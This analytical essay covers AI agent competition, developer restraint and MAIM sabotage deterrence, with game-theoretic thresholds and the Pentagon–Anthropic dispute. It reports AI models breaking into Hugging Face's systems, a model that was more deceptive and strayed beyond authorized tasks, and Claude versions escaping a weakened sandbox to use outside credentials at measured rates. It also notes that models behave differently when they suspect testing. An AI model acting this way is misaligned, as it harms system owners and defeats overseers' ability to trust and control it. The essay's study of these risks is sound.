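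*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a simpler failure. Nine identical agents each had one job left and had to choose between two facilities, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two, so the group could finish at most eight. In all 24 runs in which agents running one model saw a record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger facility, and the group finished six jobs. Agents that run on the same model and see the same information tend to make the same choice, even when some of them would do better to choose differently. The researchers also gave agents private random numbers and told those with a number below 0.22 to use the smaller facility, which would fill it with two agents on average.

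These experiments did not involve selection, because the agents stayed the same throughout and nobody replaced them. The facility experiment also had no variation for selection to act on. The results are evidence that a world with many agents can go badly, but not that selfish agents will spread in it. But if researchers in the simulated laboratory could choose new agents each week, each might prefer one that took more of the budget for its own user's jobs. Selection would then favor agents that made the shared problem worse. To test this, the experiment would need to run for many rounds and let users switch between agents that differ in how much they take.

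### Restraint by developers

Companies sometimes hold back models despite competition. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its work on a coming model, Astra, which it had found to pose potentially critical cybersecurity risks. The pause may have been the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It followed an incident in which OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol but not Astra, broke into Hugging Face's systems.

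Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, so it increased its monitoring of agents. It also improved the isolation of its test environments. OpenAI also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from use even inside the company. Astra's release slipped by some weeks. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

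In November 2026 the security news site Help Net Security reported how often Anthropic's models used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that an agent is not supposed to leave. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A drop that large between versions would easily cancel a 5% advantage for weakly constrained agents if it carried over to real work. It may not carry over fully, because Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model can do well on a test by inferring what the test rewards, then behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

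OpenAI never put GPT-6.1 Astra on sale, so the company rejected it before customers could, and the case is not evidence that the market rewarded safety. The same is true of the change between Claude versions unless Anthropic made it in response to customers, and the test results cannot be used to determine whether it did. Buyers may still have influenced both companies indirectly. A business that uses an agent on its servers wants one that stays within the systems assigned to it, and developers may expect to lose such buyers after a scandal.

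Reputation with investors is another possible reason for OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public that summer. But days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. The two companies had much the same reason to look responsible but took opposite positions, so investors' opinion cannot be the whole explanation. Legal risk may also have contributed, since a developer whose model breaks into another company's systems could be sued. However, OpenAI publicly gave safety as its reason, and nothing in the reports shows that a court or regulator forced the decision.

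These cases count against the strongest version of Hendrycks's argument, in which competition prevents developers from holding back. OpenAI held back while its main rival did not, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it could have sold. But the August pause lasted only weeks, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users can withstand such a delay more easily than a small company can. The cases also involve problems that tests had found or that had already caused an embarrassing incident, so they are weaker evidence about agents whose violations are profitable and hard to see.

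### The missing population data

None of these experiments measures how common a trait is among all deployed agents, or how that changes over time. Market figures, such as those for Codex and Claude Code, count users, and safety tests measure conduct, but neither shows how many people use versions that break their rules. The Hugging Face study of model families doesn't show this either, because a published model may have millions of users or none.

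To test Hendrycks's premise, researchers would first need a regular count of agents in use, with the model version, instructions and permissions of each. They would also have to decide what counts as one lineage. Brennan and colleagues allow it to be either all the deployed copies of a model family or the successive versions of one agent configuration. The choice matters because two companies can run the same model with very different rules. It would also make sense to weight agents by how much work they do, so that an idle copy counts less than one that runs a warehouse.

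Researchers would then have to test a random sample of these agents on the same tasks each time, including tasks where breaking a rule benefits the agent and seems unlikely to be discovered. Because models may recognize tests, researchers would also need to audit records of real work. Detecting the small change in the first cycle of the worked example with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 70,000 agents in each of two surveys. After 15 cycles, the change is large enough to detect with about 250 agents per survey. Both figures assume that the tests classify every agent correctly.

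Even a clear rise in rule-breaking would not show that customers caused it. Suppose the weakly constrained share went from 10% to 11% in one cycle. Customers' switching might account for 0.45 percentage points, as in the worked example, while the other 0.55 came from new versions that were less constrained than the ones they replaced. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know which agent each user had before, which they chose next, and whether a developer changed the agent in between. They would also want to compare users who knew about an agent's violations with users who did not, and industries where violations lead to lawsuits with industries where they seldom do.

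Developers already hold part of this information. The study by Johnston and colleagues shows that OpenAI can see how people use Codex, but when a customer leaves for Claude Code, neither company can see how the customer used both products. Large businesses that run agents from several suppliers may have more complete information, because they know which agents they dropped and what they replaced them with. If they also recorded their reasons, researchers could begin to measure whether rule-breaking makes businesses more likely to keep an agent.

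## How threats of sabotage are meant to hold back AI projects

Customers can choose only among agents that developers have already built. MAIM is meant to act earlier, by deterring projects that could produce far more capable AI than any agent on sale. It works only if a government decides that such a project is not worth starting, which depends on how likely the government thinks sabotage is and how much it expects to gain from success. Most criticism of MAIM since 2025 concerns one of these two estimates.

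### From fear to sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a country whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. Better safety engineering would not reassure the country, because a well-controlled superintelligence is also a more usable weapon. Promises would not help much either. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that Russia would not be reassured by American promises of peaceful intentions.

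The danger comes more from the gap between countries than from how capable any one country's AI is. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States, which at the usual pace of progress is little reason for war. An intelligence recursion could widen that gap. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer that builds an AI able to do world-class research at 100 times human speed, then makes 10,000 copies of it. If these copies sped up progress only tenfold, the developer would make five years of ordinary progress in six months. This is why they treat a recursion as the main trigger for sabotage. The AI-assisted research that companies already do does not count as a recursion.

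A rival would learn about such a project mainly by spying. It could watch data centers, chip purchases, and the work of a developer's scientists. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is fairly easy, since security at most AI companies is lax and intelligence agencies would spy on foreign AI projects even if the stakes were low.

The rival's options form an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps. The first is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade the project. Then come open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The lower steps are less likely to start a war, and a government that suffers one can still back down before the next. They also let an attacker find out whether mild methods are enough, as David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the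 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this arrangement to stay stable without maintenance. They want governments to build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also want governments to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and what each step of the ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Governments should not fortify AI projects so heavily that rivals can no longer reach them, and they should allow inspections, eventually with help from AI, so that a rival can tell a recursion from a data center that only serves consumers. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give governments a reason to let the inspectors in.

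### When the threat is large enough

Suppose a government is deciding whether to race for superintelligence. Success is worth V, a sabotaged project costs C, and abstaining is worth 0. If p is the chance of sabotage, racing is worth (1 − p) × V − p × C on average. The threat deters the government only if this is negative, which requires:

p > V / (V + C)

| Value of success compared with the cost of a sabotaged project | Sabotage must be more likely than |
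|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times as large | 75% |
| 10 times as large | 91% |
| 100 times as large | 99% |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a possible route to dominating every other country, which suggests that V is very large. A government that agreed with them would be hard to deter. But its rivals would also have more to fear from its success and more reason to attack, so p should rise with V.

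The risk of losing control makes deterrence easier. Suppose that keeping control of a superintelligence would be worth ten times C, that losing control would be equally bad, and that the government puts the chance of losing control at 30%. Finishing the project is then worth only four times C on average, and the chance of sabotage needed to deter the government falls from 91% to 80%. If the government puts the chance of losing control at 50%, finishing is worth nothing on average, and it has no reason to race even without a threat. MAIM therefore works best on governments that already take the dangers of AI seriously, though these governments also need deterring the least.

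Sabotage requires a rival to notice the project in time, decide to attack, and succeed. If each step is 80% likely given the one before, the chance of sabotage is about 51%. That is just enough to deter the project when V equals C, but far too low when V is ten times C, which would require a chance of about 91%, or about 97% at each step.

Deterrence depends on what the racing government believes the odds are, and governments don't decide by the average outcome alone. Abecassis notes that cautious leaders might give up a project they expected to fail, even if the average outcome favored it, and that fear of a rival can push leaders into gambles they would normally refuse.

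### Losing a program or giving it up

Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organization, that a state faces essentially the same outcome, "loss of the program", whether it halts its AI development or its rivals sabotage it. The state might as well race and hope to escape sabotage. In the formula, C is then close to zero. If C is a hundredth of V, for example, sabotage must be 99% likely for the threat to deter the state. Abecassis likewise thinks that a mere delay would not deter a government that hoped to dominate the world.

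Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to race. Threats tied to the riskiest methods, such as letting AI systems improve AI on their own, would push that government toward safer ones. The government would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it ignored several warnings, other countries would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures.

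The point about risky methods answers more of the objection than Hendrycks and Khoja make explicit. Suppose an ordinary AI program, without a recursion, is worth five times C, and a successful recursion is worth ten times C. A government that forgoes the recursion keeps its ordinary program, so abstaining is worth five times C rather than 0. If sabotage would destroy the ordinary program too, a 45% chance of sabotage is enough to deter the government. The objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr holds against a demand to stop all AI development, since the government then loses its program whether it complies or is sabotaged, but it is much weaker against a demand to give up one kind of research.

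However, this depends on how much the sabotage would destroy. If it stopped the recursion but left the ordinary program intact, it would have to be 83% likely. A precise attack is a weaker deterrent than a broad one, but a broad attack would hit ordinary businesses and their customers and would be more likely to start a war. Similarly, in MIRI's essay, Abecassis thinks sabotage of AI projects alone is too weak a threat, so states would have to threaten other targets as well. That would move MAIM from denial toward punishment, which is more dangerous.

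Deterrence is also harder if a government expects its rival to race, because it may then be defeated whether it abstains or has its project sabotaged. If defeat is as bad as success is good, and each is worth ten times C, the threat deters only if sabotage is 95% likely. For deterrence to work, each government therefore has to believe that threats are holding back the other one too.

### Speed and visibility

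Abecassis warns that a recursion could go too fast for rivals to identify it and react, and that a government that waits for one leaves itself almost no margin for error. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay written after the 2025 reply, Mazarr adds that the first country to reach superintelligence could use it to block the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time. That is probably enough time for one attack, but it may not be enough to escalate gradually. A government that begins with covert sabotage, waits to see whether it worked and then threatens something worse could use up several months, and it would not know in advance how many it had. The faster a recursion might go, the more reason a rival has to skip the milder steps, which are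 supposed to make MAIM safe.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as a threshold, governments could agree on earlier ones. Abecassis also favors an earlier threshold, set at advanced chip production or at the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Those are much easier to observe than a change in how a company does its research. But an earlier threshold requires governments to give up more, so each has more reason to break the agreement. In the example above, a government that could keep its ordinary program was deterred once sabotage of everything became 45% likely. If the threshold ruled out the ordinary program as well, abstaining would again be worth 0, and the chance of sabotage needed to deter the government would return to 91%.

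Even if AI progress is not very fast, a rival may misjudge it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress because new algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost much less than leading American ones. A rival would also have to watch a dozen or more laboratories in the United States alone. Spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to steal its methods, so the monitoring could itself increase tension.

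Arnold worries that American analysts might miss a new design in China, or misread a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service as a bid for superintelligence. False alarms could start a war, and they also weaken deterrence. Suppose V equals C and a government that abstains still faces a 20% chance of sabotage by mistake. The chance of sabotage if it races must then exceed 60% to deter it, instead of 50%, because abstaining no longer guarantees its safety.

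Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race for superintelligence, and that MAIM at least proposes inspections and regular talks. This is a good defense against the charge that MAIM creates the danger. It does less to show that the threats would deter anyone, because they work only with good information, even if that would be lacking in any race.

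Abecassis considers this approach circular because governments need inspections to know when to carry out a threat, yet are supposed to obtain those inspections by making threats. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with the spying and sabotage that countries can already do alone, and add verification later. Their reply holds if spying alone is reliable enough to begin with, which Arnold doubts.

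### Thresholds, attribution and retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks much of what made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the country under attack can see where it came from. AI development has no comparable moment, because a government could hand research over to AI gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing its own successors is a clear enough threshold, and that deterrence doesn't need precise thresholds. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem unwilling to test the limit.

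The comparison makes MAIM look better than it is. When a power grid fails, everyone notices, even if nobody agreed beforehand how large a failure would count. Companies automate research gradually and internally. Even a company whose AI writes most of its code, as Anthropic's can, is not yet running a recursion, because people still direct the research. A foreign intelligence service might find it very hard to tell when a recursion had begun. Vague thresholds can still make a government cautious, but they make it easier for that government to believe it has not yet gone too far.

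Wildeford and Delaney also argue that victims may be unable to tell who attacked them, particularly if AI can imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a government loses its project no matter who sabotaged it. The formula supports this answer, since p is the chance of sabotage by anyone. An attacker who expects to remain unknown also has less reason to fear retaliation, which makes an attack more likely.

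Anonymity makes sabotage safer for the attacker, but it works against another part of Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. They say that if talks fail, early attacks can serve to warn a government that it has crossed a line. An attack that looks like a technical fault cannot do this, and a government that blames a failed training run on bad luck may start another.

Wildeford and Delaney consider retaliation the biggest problem with threats of sabotage. A government can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of stopping a project, and the attacker thinks retaliation would be as bad as the domination it fears. The attacker should then go ahead only if it thinks the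 chance of retaliation is less than half the chance of domination without the attack.

This is very close to the threat that Hendrycks and Khoja cite to show that vague thresholds can work. If it does protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks, it should also make China hesitate to attack an American data center or its power supply. Hendrycks and Khoja expect officials to come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war and sabotage as self-defense. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may well be right, but attitudes would have to change in both countries before a recursion begins. If the would-be attacker alone accepted the new view, it would be more willing to attack, but its target would be just as willing to retaliate.

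### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

In March 2026, the Iranian government attacked large data centers with drones, damaging three that belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that drones directly struck two in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. It cites the Uptime Institute, which described the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the largest companies that rent out computing power.

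In September, six months after the March drone strikes, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon could not recover data held only in one of the Emirati zones and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. The March drones may not account for all of the loss in Bahrain, because Iran claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles (*Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, TechSpot, 2026).

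These attacks support the claim that data centers are physically vulnerable. Iran put parts of one of the world's largest cloud networks out of service for months without needing the most advanced weapons. A government planning a recursion in a few large, exposed buildings should therefore take the threat of a strike seriously.

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain are not evidence that threats of sabotage deter anyone. Iran fired on the Gulf states in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Nothing in that report suggests that Iran was trying to stop an AI project or had warned anyone against starting one. Iran was already at war, so it risked less by striking data centers than a country at peace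 would have. The data centers were also in small states without nuclear weapons, whereas China would have to expect a far more dangerous response to a strike on American soil.

The case also provides little evidence about whether an attack could stop a large AI program. Amazon committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, and the loss of a few sites in the Gulf is small by comparison. But the sites served ordinary customers, some of whom permanently lost data. An attack on an AI project that shared its buildings with other services could also destroy their customers' data.

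A successful attack also gives others a reason to protect themselves. The Emirates are considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that developers can easily bury the largest ones, which give off enormous heat, and say protecting a whole project would be slow and laborious. If they are right, MAIM has some years before fortification undermines it. A program that moved only its most sensitive work underground might need less time.

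### Delay without stalemate

Sabotage may do more to slow AI projects than to end them. MIRI's essay cites Stuxnet, malware that successfully damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. An AI developer can also restart from a saved version of its model. In war games about superintelligence that Abecassis has observed, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued at a slower pace. He had not yet seen sabotage halt development in these games, though he says the sample is limited. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

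Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic, partly because the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Their goal for MAIM is also more modest than the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests. They want it to hold off a destabilizing bid for AI dominance for some years, until governments can agree on an arrangement that is easier to verify. Sabotage that delayed a project by a year or two would help considerably with that, even if it deterred nobody.

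Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, estimates a roughly 25% chance that MAIM works as a description of what will happen. This figure is the product of three estimates. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage then delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down after such a delay.

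The first two estimates give a 42% chance of sabotage that causes a substantial delay. An American government that accepted this figure would not be deterred if V equaled C. The figure is also just short of the 45% needed when an entire ordinary program is at stake as well. Delaney's figures are rough personal judgments, and a six-month delay is much milder than the ruined project in the formula. Still, deterrence would need either a considerably higher chance of successful sabotage or a government with more to lose than to gain.

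Other RAND proposals would make sabotage less likely to succeed. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and harden their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making American AI more resilient. Measures that protect a data center from an unjustified attack also protect a recursion inside it. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances, with no single moment when one country could seize control of everything. In that case V is small at every step, and there is little to deter. If he is wrong, a country that followed his advice would be harder to stop when it was about to seize control. Hendrycks and Khoja think a secretive, heavily fortified race would cause panic.

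MAIM is most convincing against a large, centralized recursion that rivals can see coming months ahead, when the country running it has a profitable ordinary AI industry to lose and doubts that it could control the result. It is much weaker against research that becomes autonomous gradually or moves into protected sites. Between equally determined rivals, repeated sabotage that slows both seems more likely than a stalemate in which neither attempts a recursion. These calculations also assume that a government decides whether to race, but private companies run the leading projects and may not stop when their government wants them to.

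## Whether governments control AI enough for deterrence to work

A threat can only change the behavior of someone able to act on it. Under MAIM, states threaten one another's governments, but in the United States companies have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI, as Patell and Guest (2026) acknowledge in *Demonstrating Restraint*. To call off a project, an American official would have to order a company to stop work on its model, and the company would have to comply. If the model was already in use, someone would also have to stop each copy.

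### Sabotage and restraint in advance

A rival that wrecks a data center stops the training run inside it, regardless of who owns the building or what the local government wanted. Sabotage under MAIM could therefore stop a private project even in a country whose government had no control over its AI companies.

A company might be easier to deter than its government. It would capture only part of the value of superintelligence, which would make V smaller in the deterrence condition, and an attack could destroy its existing business, which would make C larger. But executives may never see the intelligence behind a foreign warning, and they may expect their government to protect them. They may also worry more about a domestic competitor than about foreign saboteurs.

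Restraint in advance requires a chain of command, because someone has to halt the project before a rival attacks it. Suppose three companies could each start an intelligence recursion, and the government has an 80% chance of stopping any one of them. If the three outcomes are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one company goes ahead, so the government could be attacked even if it took the threat entirely seriously.

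The rival might not believe that the company had acted alone. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Observers like these would see recursion by a private company as a broken promise by Washington. In discussing promises about how the United States would use powerful AI, Patell and Guest also point out that a state's intentions can change when its officials do. A promise not to build powerful AI has the same weakness.

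### What a government can order a company to do

For domestic AI, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend only "light-touch legislation", such as mandatory testing and clearer liability, a middle course between no government involvement and nationalization. The tests would check whether a model could help someone build weapons. The liability rules would hold developers partly responsible by default when someone uses their AI to cause serious harm. They prefer liability to licensing because good safety practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up.

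These rules could make companies more careful, but neither lets an official stop a training run. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities only once it has them, and liability applies only after harm has occurred. That is too late for a recursion, which Hendrycks and colleagues think people may have only one chance to get right.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose hardware controls that go further. AI chips could require regular authorization and stop working without it, and rival states could set up joint off-switches for AI projects. A government with such a switch could stop a project without the company's cooperation. But they propose chip authorization mainly to make smuggled chips useless. Using it to shut down a domestic company would require far more government power than testing and liability do, and the government would have to establish that power before a crisis.

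The American government has improvised its controls on AI. An August 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety describes a White House framework under which companies can volunteer their models for up to 30 days of cybersecurity review before deployment. According to the newsletter, the government has also tried to restrict access to leading models case by case, first by labeling a company a supply chain risk and then through export controls. US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems.

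A working off switch would help if someone has the authority to order its use. The review would help less, because a recursion would happen inside a company, among models it had not yet released. A company could follow every deployment rule while its AIs designed their successors.

Under light-touch law, MAIM can therefore work as a system of sabotage, but not as one of deterrence, in which governments hold back because they fear sabotage. MAIM's defenders could reply that a government facing a credible threat of attack would quickly find the powers it needed. In 2026 the American government did act against an AI company within days, though for a different purpose.

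### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's models for national security work. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to agree, and threatened either to ban it as a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the ban.

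The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The majority held that the President and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse).

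Both rulings are about what the government buys, so neither settles whether a government can stop an AI project. The ban was also narrow. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley, government lawyers told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work. Anthropic kept developing new models, and in April it announced Mythos, which the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using while the government was still defending the ban in court.

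The appeals court's deference suggests that judges might accept an order to halt a recursion. In April the same court had refused to suspend the ban, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. An order issued to prevent an attack on American soil would have an even stronger justification. But the government would still need a law authorizing the order, and the California ruling shows that judges may strike down measures that go beyond the law.

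The dispute also gives a reason to doubt that more government control would make AI safer. The company wanted limits and the government wanted them removed. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and the Pentagon has since expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. In effect, a large customer selected against a supplier that insisted on restrictions. The restrictions were contract terms, so this is not evidence that rule-breaking agents spread faster. But a government with firm control over its AI companies could use that control to loosen the rules as easily as to stop a dangerous project.

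### How fast a copy can be stopped

Trump's order took effect fastest where Claude was easy to block. The federal personnel office cut off access the same day, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days, and in September it was still moving classified work to other models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

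The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a report from the Korean news site iNews24. It had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of several military systems, including Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir, where Claude helped sort and analyze information. The Pentagon thus took about seven months to remove one supplier's models, even though replacements were available and the president was demanding it.

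Anthropic could not have sped this up by switching Claude off. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what users ask. It can limit use there only by contract. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before it replaces the old one. Anthropic also told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch", as Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*.

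The appeals court nevertheless accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two courts' findings are compatible because Anthropic shapes a model before delivering it but cannot send that copy new instructions afterwards. According to Stanciuc, restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A government that wanted delivered agents to stop in an emergency would have to arrange this beforehand or go through each customer.

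Most commercial agents are easier to stop, because they run on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud provider. An order to a few companies could cut off millions of these agents within hours, though it would also interrupt their ordinary work. But developers may not know everything their models are doing. Several confirmed in 2026 that models had reached real outside systems during tests, according to the Center for AI Safety.

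### Models that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help or permission. Hendrycks and colleagues describe dangerous models released this way as "irreversibly proliferated" and warn that users can easily remove the models' safeguards.

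Suppose a company first offers a model only through its own servers and publishes the weights two weeks later. During those two weeks, an order to the company could probably stop the model almost everywhere. Afterwards, neither the company's own government nor a foreign one could recall it, so any precaution has to come before publication. Hendrycks and colleagues call for thorough testing and an independent risk evaluation before anyone releases the weights of a model that might be able to create weapons of mass destruction.

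Open-weight models are also catching up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the best of them were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber abilities, down from six to ten months in 2025. If that gap holds, a government that withdraws a dangerous agent from the market has perhaps half a year before anyone can download something similar. The White House was planning in August to extend its voluntary review to open-weight models, but the review would not bind Chinese developers.

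Governments would still have some influence over published models. Large models need expensive chips, so most users rent access from a hosting company, and officials can order these companies to remove a model. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to track where advanced chips are. These measures could greatly reduce the number of copies in use, but would work less well against small models and against hosts in countries that refuse to cooperate.

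### States that depend on agents

Even a government with the legal power to shut agents down may become unwilling to use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Elections are the most visible reason for governments to care what people want, but states also need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the administration. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that treats people badly enough risks a revolt. If AI took over these roles, governments would have less reason to listen to their citizens.

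Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that citizens will lose influence over a state that depends on AI, but this dependence would also make it harder for the state to turn agents off. If AI produced much of a country's output, taxes on it would fund the government, and a shutdown would cut off the money for pensions and schools. Tax offices and courts that relied on agents would no longer have the staff to do the work without them. Turning agents off would also weaken the armed forces just when a foreign threat had made the shutdown urgent. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push governments into this dependence, because those that keep relying on people may fall behind.

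The effect on deterrence can be calculated. Suppose a government can avoid sabotage only by ordering its companies to halt a project. The order costs the government k, whether or not it works, and the companies obey with probability q. If they disobey, the project continues and the chance of sabotage remains p. Success is still worth V to the government, and sabotage still costs it C. Giving the order is then worthwhile only if:

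p > (V + k/q) / (V + C)

If V equals C, the chance of sabotage must exceed these values:

| Cost of the order as a share of C | Companies always obey | Companies obey half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 60% |
| 30% | 65% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

If the government loses nothing by giving the order, the threshold for giving it is the same even if companies often ignore it. The more the government would lose, the more disobedience matters. In the bottom right of the table, the order isn't worth giving even if sabotage is certain. The government might lose little if the order affected only a separate training run, but it could lose a great deal if the same data centers also ran the agents that collected taxes and directed air defenses.

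*Gradual Disempowerment* relies more on historical comparison than on measurement. Its main comparison is with rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but oil wealth does not always make governments unresponsive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, though it continued to tax its citizens heavily. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue if they predate it.

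Institutions can correct one another, for instance when governments regulate companies and voters restrain governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also do harm, as when tobacco companies lobbied governments and shaped public opinion. Fixing one problem may also worsen another. If a government taxes AI and shares out the proceeds, people who have lost their wages are better off, but they then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

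*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that such scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while society's systems erode. A country in serious disorder might not be able to keep its power stations running or pay for new chips, so AI progress could stall before the state became helpless. This is a fair criticism of the most extreme outcomes, but it does little to ease concerns about shutdown orders, because dependence on AI makes them damaging long before anything collapses.

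The Pentagon's removal of Claude could also count against Kulveit and colleagues, since a government at war gave up an agent embedded in its military systems. But the Pentagon was changing suppliers. If it had needed to do without agents altogether, it would have had nothing to replace Claude, and seven months would probably not have been enough time.

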